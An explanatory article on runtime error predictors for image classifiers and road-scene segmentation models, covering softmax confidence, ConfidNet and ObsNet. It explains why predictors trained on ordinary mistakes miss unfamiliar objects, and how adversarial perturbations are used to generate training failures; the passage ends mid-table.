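# Why error predictors trained on ordinary mistakes miss unfamiliar inputs, and how to make useful negative examples

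## What is an error predictor, and how does its job differ from spotting unfamiliar inputs?

An error predictor is a model that estimates whether another model's output is wrong. The other model, called the main model, performs a task such as naming the object in a photograph. The error predictor gives each output a score, which is high when a mistake seems likely. This score is useful because a trained classifier returns an answer for every input, including kinds of input its builders didn't anticipate. The system can use the score to pass doubtful cases to a person or to a backup with other sensors. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) calls error prediction "failure prediction" and places it at run time, when the system is operating and nobody is available to supply the right answer.

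A segmentation model for a car's camera assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) presents an error predictor for such a model. The main model used the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street photographs. These classes include road, car, person and vegetation, but no animals. The error predictor outputs a map of the estimated confidence that the main model mislabelled each pixel. Its training target was 1 where the main model's label differed from the human annotation and 0 where they agreed. If a deer walks into the road, the main model must still give its pixels some label from the list, perhaps "vegetation", and a useful error predictor would mark all of those pixels as wrong.

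### Two questions and four combinations

We can ask whether the output for the deer is wrong, and whether the deer comes from a different source than the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats these as related but separate problems. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD).

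*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines both tasks formally. Let f(x) be the main model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) the true answer. A perfect error monitor returns 1 exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). A perfect novelty monitor returns 1 exactly when x lies outside the in-distribution domain. Only the first definition depends on f, so if the carmaker installs a better segmentation model, the inputs that should trigger the error monitor change, but those that should trigger the novelty monitor stay the same.

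Since neither answer fixes the other, four combinations are possible:

- Familiar and right: a car on a dry street in daylight, labelled "car".
- Familiar and wrong: a cyclist on the same street, labelled "person" when the list has a separate class for riders. This is an ordinary mistake.
- Unfamiliar and right: a car in thick fog, labelled "car" although every training photograph showed clear weather.
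- Unfamiliar and wrong: the deer, labelled "vegetation".

Han and Zhang (2025) make the same point in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*: a classifier may label an ordinary dog photograph as a cat, yet still recognise the dog in a distorted one.

The fog and the deer are unfamiliar in different ways. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged, from new-class shift, where the correct label is not among the classifier's options. Its example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is a covariate shift, because "ape" is still correct. A meerkat is a new-class shift, because any answer the classifier can give is wrong. No input under new-class shift can therefore be "unfamiliar and right".

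Under covariate shift, a model can still classify many unfamiliar inputs correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening factor rose from two to four. Accuracy fell less when Rahman and colleagues moved one of their Cityscapes models to BDD100k, another collection of driving images, with the mean per class dropping from 41.7% to 30.3%. The brightness results don't show at which factor an image stops being in-distribution, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Judging whether the model's answer is wrong mostly avoids this problem, though it is debatable whether a dog bleached almost to white should keep its label.

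### The top-class probability as an alarm

The detector that takes the least compute uses the classifier's own output instead of a second model. The classifier's last layer produces one number z_k, a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The largest is the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs, with a low value treated as a warning of either.

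A classifier's top softmax probability is an unreliable estimate of the chance that it is right. A classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class 91% on average when fed random noise, and a CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80% on the images it got wrong. These values are high largely because the softmax's exponential turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the order of the scores is still useful, because misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tend to rank below correctly classified ones, even when all the values are high. Judging such a detector therefore requires measures that depend only on the ranking.

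AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input that should raise an alarm scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95 is measured at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the class treated as positive. It is the share of the other class that also crosses that threshold, so lower is better.

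Ten invented regions from road scenes show how both work. The alarm score is one minus the top-class probability.

| Region | Source | Label given | Correct? | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | unfamiliar | person | no | 0.45 |
| Cyclist | familiar | person | no | 0.40 |
| Garden wall | familiar | building | no | 0.30 |
| Road under snow | unfamiliar | road | yes | 0.20 |
| Distant bus | familiar | bus | yes | 0.12 |
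| Deer | unfamiliar | vegetation | no | 0.10 |
| Car in fog | unfamiliar | car | yes | 0.08 |
| House | familiar | building | yes | 0.05 |
| Parked car | familiar | car | yes | 0.03 |
| Dry road | familiar | road | yes | 0.01 |

For the error question, four labels are wrong and six are right, which makes 24 pairs of one wrong and one right. The cow, the cyclist and the wall each score higher than all six correct regions, which accounts for 18 pairs. The deer scores higher than only four, because the snowy road and the bus rank above it. AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 92%. For FPR95, catching at least 95% of four errors means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop to the deer's score of 0.10. The snowy road and the bus are also flagged at that threshold, so FPR95 is 2/6, or 33%.

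Testing for novelty uses the same detector and scores, but different labels. The targets are now the cow, the snowy road, the deer and the foggy car, which score higher than 6, 4, 3 and 3 of the six familiar regions, respectively. AUROC falls to 16/24, or 67%. The threshold drops to 0.08, and three of the six familiar regions cross it, so FPR95 is 50%.

A reader comparing published figures must also check which class each paper treats as positive. Suppose correct answers are positive and the score is the top-class probability itself. AUROC stays at 92%, because reversing both the labels and the order of the scores cancels out. But FPR95 changes to 25%, because keeping all six correct regions requires a threshold of 0.80, and only one of the four errors, the deer at 0.90, gets through. FPR95 now measures the share of errors accepted instead of the share of correct answers rejected. Guérin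 and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues code an error as 1, while Han and Zhang code a correct answer as 1. Researchers also often use "negative example" for a training example that should raise the alarm, even where their metric counts it as positive.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that the baseline found errors with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, it distinguished weblog text from newswire with an AUROC of only 61%.

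Later work has mostly failed to find a better error detector than softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat it across a realistic range of failures, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for medical images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a rival score that applies six mild distortions to an image and checks whether the prediction holds. On clean images and convolutional networks with frozen weights, the rival's AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. But the rival was much better at separating clean images from ones that an attacker had altered slightly to mislead the network. It reached an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the altered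 images tended to get higher confidence.

### A second network that learns confidence

A weakness of the maximum softmax probability is that it is by definition the largest class probability, whether or not that class is correct. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed instead using the probability the main model gives to the true class. If that probability exceeds 1/2, no other class can match it, so the answer is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be above 1/K, so the answer is wrong. The answer can be right or wrong between these two values, which are about 0.05 and 0.5 for a 19-class road model.

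The true class is unknown at run time, so a second network has to estimate its probability from the input. Corbière and colleagues named theirs ConfidNet. They first train the main model as usual and freeze it, then feed the features from its penultimate layer into five additional layers that output a single number between 0 and 1. They train these new layers to reduce the squared difference between that number and the probability the main model gave the true class of each training image. Finally, they fine-tune a separate copy of the feature layers for ConfidNet alone, which leaves the main model's predictions unchanged.

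Corbière and colleagues also tried training the second network on a plain right-or-wrong label, but got weaker results on CIFAR-10 and on CamVid, a road-scene dataset. Their intuition is that a graded target gives the second network more information when the main model makes few mistakes.

ConfidNet improved slightly on the baseline on CamVid, raising AUROC from 84.42% to 85.02% and lowering FPR95 from 63.87% to 61.52%, but others have had trouble reproducing the gain elsewhere. When Rahman and colleagues trained a network to predict true-class probability on Cityscapes, it did worse than the softmax baseline for one of their two segmentation models, with an AUROC of 90.29% against 91.54%. Their own error predictor, trained jointly with the main model, reached 94.35%, so a learned predictor can beat softmax on familiar street scenes. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that ConfidNet does not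 generalise beyond the settings its inventors chose, although it beat plain softmax on tissue slides in their own results.

The deer poses a more basic problem for this design because its true class is not on the list. The quantity ConfidNet learns to predict is therefore undefined for it. One could set the target to zero, but the training data would then have to include the deer or a substitute.

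### Which question should a safety monitor answer?

Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a safety monitor is to stop wrong outputs, and that researchers should score it only on how well it does so. In the table of ten regions, a perfect novelty monitor would flag the cow, the snowy road, the deer and the foggy car. It would miss both ordinary mistakes and reject two correct answers.

They repeated the exercise on real data. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector for 27 OOD datasets and two network architectures, and count the errors it caught. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, every image the detector rejected was an error, but in most cases it still missed more than 7% of the errors. With covariate shifts, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers. The 7% figure probably understates the share of errors that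 novelty detection would miss in practice. All the missed errors are on familiar images, so their share depends on how many novel images the experimenters include. A car that encounters a deer once a year would make a far larger share of its errors on familiar streets.

One argument for flagging every unfamiliar input is that a correct answer on such an input may be luck. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a brittle implicit contract in machine learning, under which systems need to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses similar reasoning in a report with the company Daedalean. It notes that its performance guarantees assume developers have correctly identified and sampled the operating space, so it looks for ways to ensure that inputs fall within known limits and sets aside the detection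 of low confidence. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise define OOD data as semantically different inputs on which the model should make no prediction. Both sides would flag inputs from new classes, so this definition narrows their disagreement to cases like the car in the fog, where a familiar object appears in unfamiliar conditions.

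*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the precautionary side. Three of its five authors also worked on the Guérin paper. The main model finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The novelty monitor checks whether four simple image properties, such as brightness, fall within their training range. The error monitor checks whether the main model's internal values fall inside the region that correct detections occupied. The main model failed on 20.2% of ordinary test images. Each monitor caught failures on about 4% of all images, but the novelty monitor needlessly rejected 15% of images, compared with 6.6% for the error monitor.

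The results were reversed on corrupted images. Under heavy noise, the main model failed on 81.6% of images. The novelty monitor caught every failure, while the error monitor caught failures on just 4.7% of images. But the novelty monitor did so by rejecting every image, and it rejected nearly all of them under light noise too, where the main model was still right about two-thirds of the time. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because they consider such corruption rare. They advise filtering out clearly novel inputs first, then predicting errors on the rest. They fitted their error monitor only on correct detections, so the comparison doesn't show how one trained on failures would have done. Their novelty monitor also has a weakness, since a deer on an otherwise normal runway would barely change any of the four image properties it measures.

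## Why does a predictor trained on ordinary mistakes miss unfamiliar inputs?

An error predictor needs examples of the main model being wrong, and these usually come from the model's mistakes on familiar data. A good model makes few such mistakes, so the predictor has few examples to learn from. None of those examples show errors on unfamiliar inputs, and collecting more familiar data doesn't change that, even though it provides more mistakes.

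### Scarcity

Han and Zhang trained error predictors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of which was 96.98% accurate and so made about 302 mistakes on 10,000 test images. They trained the predictors on 70% of those images and tested them on the rest. If the mistakes were split in the same proportion, the training set contained about 211 mistakes and 6,789 correct answers. A predictor that always answered "correct" would be right 97% of the time.

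Models make more mistakes on harder tasks. The same architecture was 84.54% accurate on CIFAR-100, which gives about 1,546 mistakes. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it was 76.13% accurate, which gives about 11,900. Having too few mistakes is therefore mainly a problem for accurate models, which people are also most likely to deploy.

The standard response is to give each mistake more weight in training. Han and Zhang filled half of every training batch with mistakes. If one pass covers 7,000 images, each mistake appears about 17 times per pass and about 500 times over their 30 passes. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) instead multiplied the loss on errors by two or three when training a detector for road scenes.

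A short calculation shows what such weighting changes. Let η(x) be the probability that the main model is wrong on input x. With the usual loss for yes-or-no targets, the ideal predictor outputs η(x). If errors count w times as much, the ideal output becomes

wη(x) / (wη(x) + 1 − η(x)).

Giving each mistake a weight of w = 32 roughly balances 302 mistakes against 9,698 correct answers. An input with a 3% chance of error then scores about 0.5 instead of 0.03. But the new score always rises with the chance of error, η(x), so the inputs keep their order and AUROC stays the same. Repeating each mistake w times has the same effect.

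Balancing can still help real networks train, because they are not ideal. Rahman and colleagues attribute much of their improvement in finding errors to their balanced loss. Corbière and colleagues had less success with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network finds hard. It did about as well as the plain right-or-wrong loss, which they had already rejected in favour of true-class probability.

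Weighting or repeating mistakes doesn't add new kinds of failure. *ShiftGuard* (2026) lists the mistakes of a ten-class image classifier, which are heavily concentrated in a few confusions. The classifier mistook 67 dogs for cats and 66 cats for dogs, while the next most common confusion, cats mistaken for birds, occurred 28 times. A predictor that sees each of these cat and dog photographs 500 times may learn a lot about cats and dogs, or just memorise the photographs, but it still won't have seen an unfamiliar object such as a teapot.

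In segmentation, the number of distinct mistakes is much smaller than the number of wrong pixels. Every pixel is a training example, so even a few hundred photographs contain a great many wrong pixels, but those along one badly drawn kerb are nearly copies of a single mistake.

Another option is to collect mistakes from the main model's own training data, which is usually the largest labelled set available. But the model has already fitted those labels, so it makes few mistakes on them. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier was 95.56% accurate on its 45,000 training images but only 65.96% accurate on 5,000 held-out images. It therefore made about 2,000 mistakes on the training images and 1,700 on the held-out images, even though the training set was nine times larger.

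The drawback of held-out data is that there is less of it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both the training and held-out sets, so the small held-out set contained very few mistakes. Training ConfidNet on the held-out set instead of the training set lowered its area under the precision-recall curve for errors (higher is better) from 57.3% to 33.4% for one of the two MNIST classifiers. On CIFAR-100, where held-out mistakes were plentiful, the switch made almost no difference. A larger held-out set would help the error predictor but take data away from the main model.

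Training errors should therefore become scarcer as main models improve. Besnier and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced their segmentation network with the newer DeepLab v3+ in a test with unfamiliar vehicles. The FPR95 of the softmax baseline improved from 63.5% to 60.3%, while ConfidNet's worsened from 61.6% to 64.5%. They attribute this to the newer network making fewer errors for ConfidNet to learn from. That is plausible, but the networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer errors.

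### Coverage

Suppose now that mistakes are plentiful. Let g(x) be the error predictor's output, and let e be 1 if the main model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Training minimises the average loss over N familiar examples:

L(g) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(g(x_i), e_i).

As N grows, this average approaches

L(g) = ∫ p_in(x) E[ℓ(g(x), e) | x] dx,

where p_in(x) is the density of familiar inputs and E[· | x] is the average over possible true answers for x. Where p_in(x) is zero, the product inside the integral is zero whatever g outputs. Take two predictors that agree on every familiar street scene but disagree about a deer, one scoring it 0.99 and the other 0.01. They have exactly the same loss, so minimising the loss gives no reason to choose the better one. ConfidNet's squared-error loss is also an average over familiar examples, so its graded target doesn't remove this freedom.

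A real network's output for the deer depends on how it extrapolates, and therefore on its architecture, its starting weights and the features it uses. Extrapolation sometimes works, but the training objective doesn't ensure that it will.

### Two overlapping classes

A one-dimensional example shows what the ideal error predictor would do with unlimited familiar data. Each input is a number x, drawn with equal probability from class A or class B. Both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean −2 for A and 2 for B. The main model answers A below 0 and B above 0, which is the best possible rule.

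For a positive x, the model is wrong if the input came from A. The density of B divided by the density of A is

exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−(x + 2)²/2) = exp(4x),

so the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(4x)). The negative side mirrors this, and the ideal error predictor is

g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(4|x|)).

| x | Ideal error score | Density of familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
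| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Suppose an object from a new class appears at x = 10. The main model predicts B, which is certainly wrong, so the score should be 1. The ideal predictor outputs 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. That score would be correct for the familiar inputs it was trained on, because a familiar input at x = 10 would almost certainly belong to B. The predictor has learned where the known classes overlap, which doesn't help it detect an object from a new class.

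More data from familiar inputs doesn't help. The main model is wrong on 2.3% of them, or about 228 mistakes in 10,000 examples and 22,750 in a million. In both cases, about 94% of the mistakes lie within a distance of 1 from the boundary. A familiar input farther than 10 from the boundary turns up less than once in 10¹⁵ draws, so with any realistic sample, a neural network's output at 10 is extrapolation. Unlimited data would determine the predictor's output there, because the density is not zero, but that output would be wrong.

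The ideal predictor does better when a new class falls mostly between A and B, where the error scores are high. For example, if the new inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, it separates them from familiar inputs with an AUROC of about 86%. If their mean is 10 instead, the AUROC is close to 0%, far worse than guessing. Such a predictor should therefore catch new objects that look ambiguous to the main model and miss those that look like extreme examples of a known class.

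An alarm based on unfamiliarity makes the opposite mistake. If it ranks lower-density inputs as more suspicious, it ranks x = 4 above x = 0, because the density at 4 is half as high. But the model is almost certainly right at 4 and no better than chance at 0.

Real classifiers show the same conflict. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that detectors that use a network's features to spot unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse than softmax confidence at predicting errors. When these feature distances were combined with softmax confidence, most of their information about class separation was redundant. The useful addition was how unusual an image's features were compared with those of correctly classified images of the predicted class, in directions that the main class differences don't explain. In *ShiftGuard*, misclassified images were farther on average from the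 centre of their predicted class than correctly classified ones (a standardised distance of 0.714 against 0.558), but adding this distance to the confidence scores made error detection slightly worse.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, conclude that a classifier needs two scores, each with its own threshold. Their main measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score cannot lower it, and only the size of the gain is informative. The gain was clear when the unfamiliar images differed greatly from the training data and marginal when they were similar.

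### What happens when animals appear

Besnier and colleagues tested an error predictor fairly directly on new objects. Their main model was SegNet, a segmentation network, and one of their datasets was CamVid, which has 367 training images and 233 test images. In one version of the test, they pasted an animal from one of 19 species, including deer, into each test image. The main model had no class for animals.

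The table compares the FPR95, in per cent, of ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout, which isn't trained on labelled mistakes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the main model many times (50 here), switching off a different random set of units each time. It then averages the class probabilities and flags the input when the average is spread over several classes.

| Test | Unfamiliar objects | Softmax | ConfidNet | Monte Carlo dropout |
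|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | none | 61.9 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| CamVid with animals | 19 species | 65.4 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| StreetHazards | 250 kinds, including dinosaurs, in simulated towns | 65.5 | 60.1 | 45.7 |
| BDD Anomaly | motorcycles and trains | 63.5 | 61.6 | 61.1 |

ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout perform equally well on ordinary errors, but ConfidNet falls 11.6 points behind once the animals are added. It still beats softmax, though by 4.5 points instead of 9.7, so some of what it learned from ordinary mistakes evidently carries over to the animals.

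The rise in ConfidNet's FPR95, from 52.2% to 60.9%, is harder to interpret because the two test sets differ. The second adds animals that cover part of the street, and it counts ordinary errors and animal pixels together. Comparing methods on the same images is safer. ConfidNet's design also accounts for part of its shortfall, since a larger detector that Besnier and colleagues trained only on ordinary errors reached 54.2% on the images with animals.

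The gap is wider on StreetHazards, at 14.4 points, and almost disappears on BDD Anomaly. It may be small there because motorcycles and trains resemble bicycles and buses, which could make them ambiguous to the main model, like the new class centred at 0 in the example. But the three methods are within 2.4 points of each other there, so the test may be too hard to show a difference between them.

Jaeger and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that error predictors don't always miss new classes. They removed ordinary mistakes from their new-class tests, so a detector only had to rank new-class images as more suspicious than correctly classified familiar ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of house numbers, ConfidNet achieved an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 94.2% on the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

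Softmax confidence did nearly as well, however, scoring 95.8% on the house numbers and 93.7% on ordinary mistakes, each half a point below ConfidNet. The most likely explanation is that the house numbers were already ambiguous to the classifier, and ConfidNet inherited this signal because it started from the classifier's features. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ConfidNet did worse than softmax on house numbers (86.5% against 88.4%) but much better on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs from 200 classes (91.4% against 84.3%). The classifiers behind those two scores were not identical, so the differences are harder to attribute to ConfidNet.

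### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

Recent studies that train only on ordinary errors and then test on new classes are hard to find. Newer work tends to add other failures to the training data or to test covariate shift. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) does the former. Its monitor starts with natural misclassifications, which the paper calls "easy negative examples", and then trains on rotated, translated and noisy images that cause more systematic failures.

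Testing under covariate shift is informative because the main model may still confuse the same pairs of classes, and if it does, training the error predictor on ordinary mistakes should help. But *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that such shifts also make a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors much harder to separate from its correct answers.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained error predictors for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. The predictors estimate whether YOLOv8 missed at least one person in a photograph, and accept or reject the image. They are scored on the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images. Without a predictor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people.

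Researchers compared several predictors on ordinary photographs and on six kinds of unfamiliar image, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather. The simplest predictor trained on YOLOv8's misses was a small network that read features from DINO, a general-purpose image model. Another method used no error labels and rejected images whose features were far from those of any training image. The small network scored higher than this method on ordinary photographs (69.1% against 65.1%) but lower on the unfamiliar images (30.0% against 32.8%).

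Their full method compares DINO's features with YOLOv8's internal ones, and training pushes the two apart when YOLOv8 misses someone. It reached 84.5% on ordinary photographs, 19.4 points ahead of the distance method. On unfamiliar images it averaged 34.2%, only 1.4 points ahead, and it trailed on sketches and handmade objects. Zimmermann and colleagues report large margins over such baselines, which is true for ordinary photographs but not for the average on unfamiliar images. The lead may have narrowed partly because YOLOv8 itself finds far fewer people in drawings and tattoos, whichever images the predictor accepts.

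Rahman and colleagues found more mixed results when they trained several error predictors on Cityscapes road scenes and tested them on two other street datasets, BDD100k and Mapillary. One predictor, a separate network trained directly on right-or-wrong labels, beat softmax on Cityscapes, with an FPR95 of 22.3% against 25.3%. It stayed slightly ahead on BDD100k, at 62.5% against 65.1%, but fell behind on Mapillary, at 53.4% against 45.4%. The pattern was the same with a second segmentation model.

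FSNet, their own predictor, did better, with an FPR95 lower than softmax's by 3.8 points on Cityscapes, 5.2 on Mapillary and 13.3 on BDD100k. It was also trained only on mistakes in familiar street scenes, but it used the segmentation model's internal features, and the two networks were trained together. Training on ordinary mistakes can therefore prepare a predictor for changed conditions, at least when the objects are familiar.

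The same experiments allow a rough comparison of the effects of scarcity and coverage. Rahman and colleagues trained FSNet on a random fifth of the Cityscapes images and then on all of them. The extra data raised AUROC on BDD100k from 83.1% to 83.2% for one segmentation model and from 84.9% to 86.9% for the other. With the full data, AUROC on Cityscapes itself was about 94% for both models, so most of the gap between the two datasets remained even with five times as many familiar images. Some of that gap would remain for any predictor, because errors on BDD100k may be harder to rank. The smaller training set probably also weakened the segmentation models.

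None of these street datasets tests what happens when the right answer is missing from the list, and the main model's ordinary mistakes cannot provide training examples of this. Corbière and colleagues had already proposed in 2019 to obtain more failures by generating errors artificially, as in adversarial training.

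## How can an adversarial attack stand in for a failure nobody has seen?

Besnier and colleagues put that proposal into practice in *Triggering Failures*. Their detector, ObsNet, trains on street photographs in which a small computed change has made the main model mislabel part of the scene. Its training data includes no deer and no photographs from outside the task. The method relies on the main model's internal activity going wrong in similar ways when an attack fools it and when a deer walks into the road. If it does, a detector trained on attacks should also flag the deer.

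### The observer network

The main model is a trained segmentation network whose weights stay frozen. The observer is a second network with a similar architecture. It receives the photograph and, through extra links called skip connections, the main model's feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that the intermediate layers compute. For each pixel, the observer outputs a number o between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the main model has mislabelled the pixel.

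With e again 1 where the main model is wrong and 0 where it is right, the observer's loss on a pixel is the binary cross-entropy

−e log o − (1 − e) log(1 − o).

An output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 on a mislabelled pixel and 0.11 on a correct one. The right-or-wrong target e, unlike ConfidNet's target, is defined for the deer, where it is always 1.

*Learning Uncertainty For Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation In Autonomous Driving* (Besnier, Picard and Briot, 2021) describes a predecessor of the observer. It is a network trained in parallel with the segmentation network to estimate how far predictions disagree, so that a car could switch to a fallback when it couldn't guarantee a target accuracy. ObsNet keeps the parallel network but trains it on errors.

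Because the observer is separate, developers can start from an existing pre-trained model. Besnier and colleagues also considered training the segmentation network itself on attacked images. This made the network more robust but less accurate, and they argue that it would still have many blind spots. A separate observer needs roughly a second network's worth of memory and computation, but Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes took 21 times as long as the observer on the same graphics card.

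They then removed parts of the observer to see which mattered. The table gives FPR95, in per cent, on the CamVid street scenes with pasted animals. None of these versions was trained on attacks.

| Observer | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Full design | 54.2 |
| Starting from random weights instead of the main model's | 55.7 |
| Without the photograph | 57.0 |
| Small network similar to ConfidNet's | 60.3 |
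| Without skip connections | 81.3 |

Without skip connections, the observer predicts errors much less well than the main model's own softmax confidence, which scores 65.4%, because it has no access to the main model's internal state. Removing the photograph lowers the observer's score by only 2.8 points, so the feature maps contain most of the useful information.

### The fast gradient sign method

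An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from the model's gradients, that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Training normally uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here L is the main model's loss for the true answer y, and ∇ₓ L lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by ε.

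Suppose a model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂. It answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. The correct answer for the input (0.3, 0.4) is A. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model is right by a margin of 0.2.

With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−s)), the gradient with respect to the input is −(2, −1)/(1 + exp(s)), or about (−0.90, 0.45). Its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.12, the attacked input is (0.18, 0.52) and its score is 0.36 − 0.52 = −0.16, so the model now outputs B.

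The margin fell by 0.36, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1. Because the change to every coordinate lowers the margin, changes too small to notice can add up to mislead an image model. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attack with ε = 0.02 shifts the score by 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.02.

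Besnier and colleagues confine the attack to part of the image by multiplying it by a mask m, which is 1 inside a chosen region and 0 elsewhere:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)) · m.

In the example, attacking only the first coordinate gives (0.18, 0.4) and a margin of −0.04, which is still enough to change the answer. Attacking only the second gives (0.3, 0.52) and a margin of +0.08, so the model remains right. ObsNet needs no special rule for failed attacks. Because e depends on the main model's actual answer, a pixel that the attack altered but the main model still labelled correctly counts as correct.

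### The training loop

For each training image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Flip and crop the annotated photograph at random, as in ordinary training.
2. Place a random shape at a random position and set the mask to 1 inside it.
3. Run the frozen main model and compute the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the pixels. On CamVid, the objective is to lower the probability of the class the main model currently predicts. On StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, it is to raise the probability of some other class, picked at random.
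4. Change each pixel value inside the shape by ε in the direction that serves this objective.
5. Run the main model again on the altered photograph, keeping its labels and feature maps.
6. Compare the labels with the human annotation to obtain e for every pixel, inside and outside the shape.
7. Give the altered photograph and the feature maps to the observer, compute its loss with extra weight on errors, and update the observer's weights only.

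The observer trains for up to 50 passes through the data. At run time, the system uses no attack and runs each network once per image.

Besnier and colleagues used small steps, setting ε to 0.02 on CamVid and 0.001 on the two other datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary image file, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one increment. The attacked stretch of road still looks like road to a person, so the human annotation remains valid. The training command published with their code differs from the paper. It sets ε on CamVid to 0.025 and uses a learning rate four times as high.

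An attack can produce enough errors to train the observer, however accurate the main model is. Attacked images also don't come from the familiar distribution, so they change the range of inputs the training examples cover. But they help with the deer only if the deer and the attacks produce similar patterns in the feature maps, which has to be tested.

### Results with and without attacks

The next table compares FPR95, in per cent, on the three datasets with unknown objects. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the main model (three here), each trained from different starting weights.

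| Test | ObsNet, no attacks | ObsNet, with attacks | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid with pasted animals | 54.2 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| StreetHazards (simulated) | 50.1 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
| BDD Anomaly (real) | 62.4 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 60.3 |

The observer trails Monte Carlo dropout on all three datasets without attacks, but leads by 4.7, 1.0 and 0.8 points with them, and takes a small fraction of the computation to run. On CamVid, the attacks help more than the larger architecture does, adding 9.6 points to the 6.1 gained by replacing the small observer with the larger one.

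The benefit shrinks from 9.6 points on pasted animals to 5.4 on simulated objects and 2.1 on real photographs. That ordering is worrying because a car will encounter real scenes. One possible reason is that pasted animals and attacked shapes, unlike a real motorcycle, both have a local pattern that stops abruptly at an outline unrelated to the scene. The observer might partly learn to find such outlines. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and all the methods in the table perform similarly on BDD Anomaly. Replacing the main model with the more accurate DeepLab v3+ didn't change the results much, with ObsNet at 58.8% and dropout at 60.0%.

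ODIN, an older method, uses adversarial steps at run time instead. It shifts each image slightly along the gradient, then measures the softmax confidence. It scored 60.0% on the CamVid animals. A faithful version for segmentation would need a separate attack for every pixel.

### Which part of the attack does the work?

Besnier and colleagues varied the attacked region on the CamVid animals and tried both attack objectives for each region. These are the FPR95 figures, in per cent:

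| Attacked region | Lower the predicted class | Raise another class |
|---|---|---|
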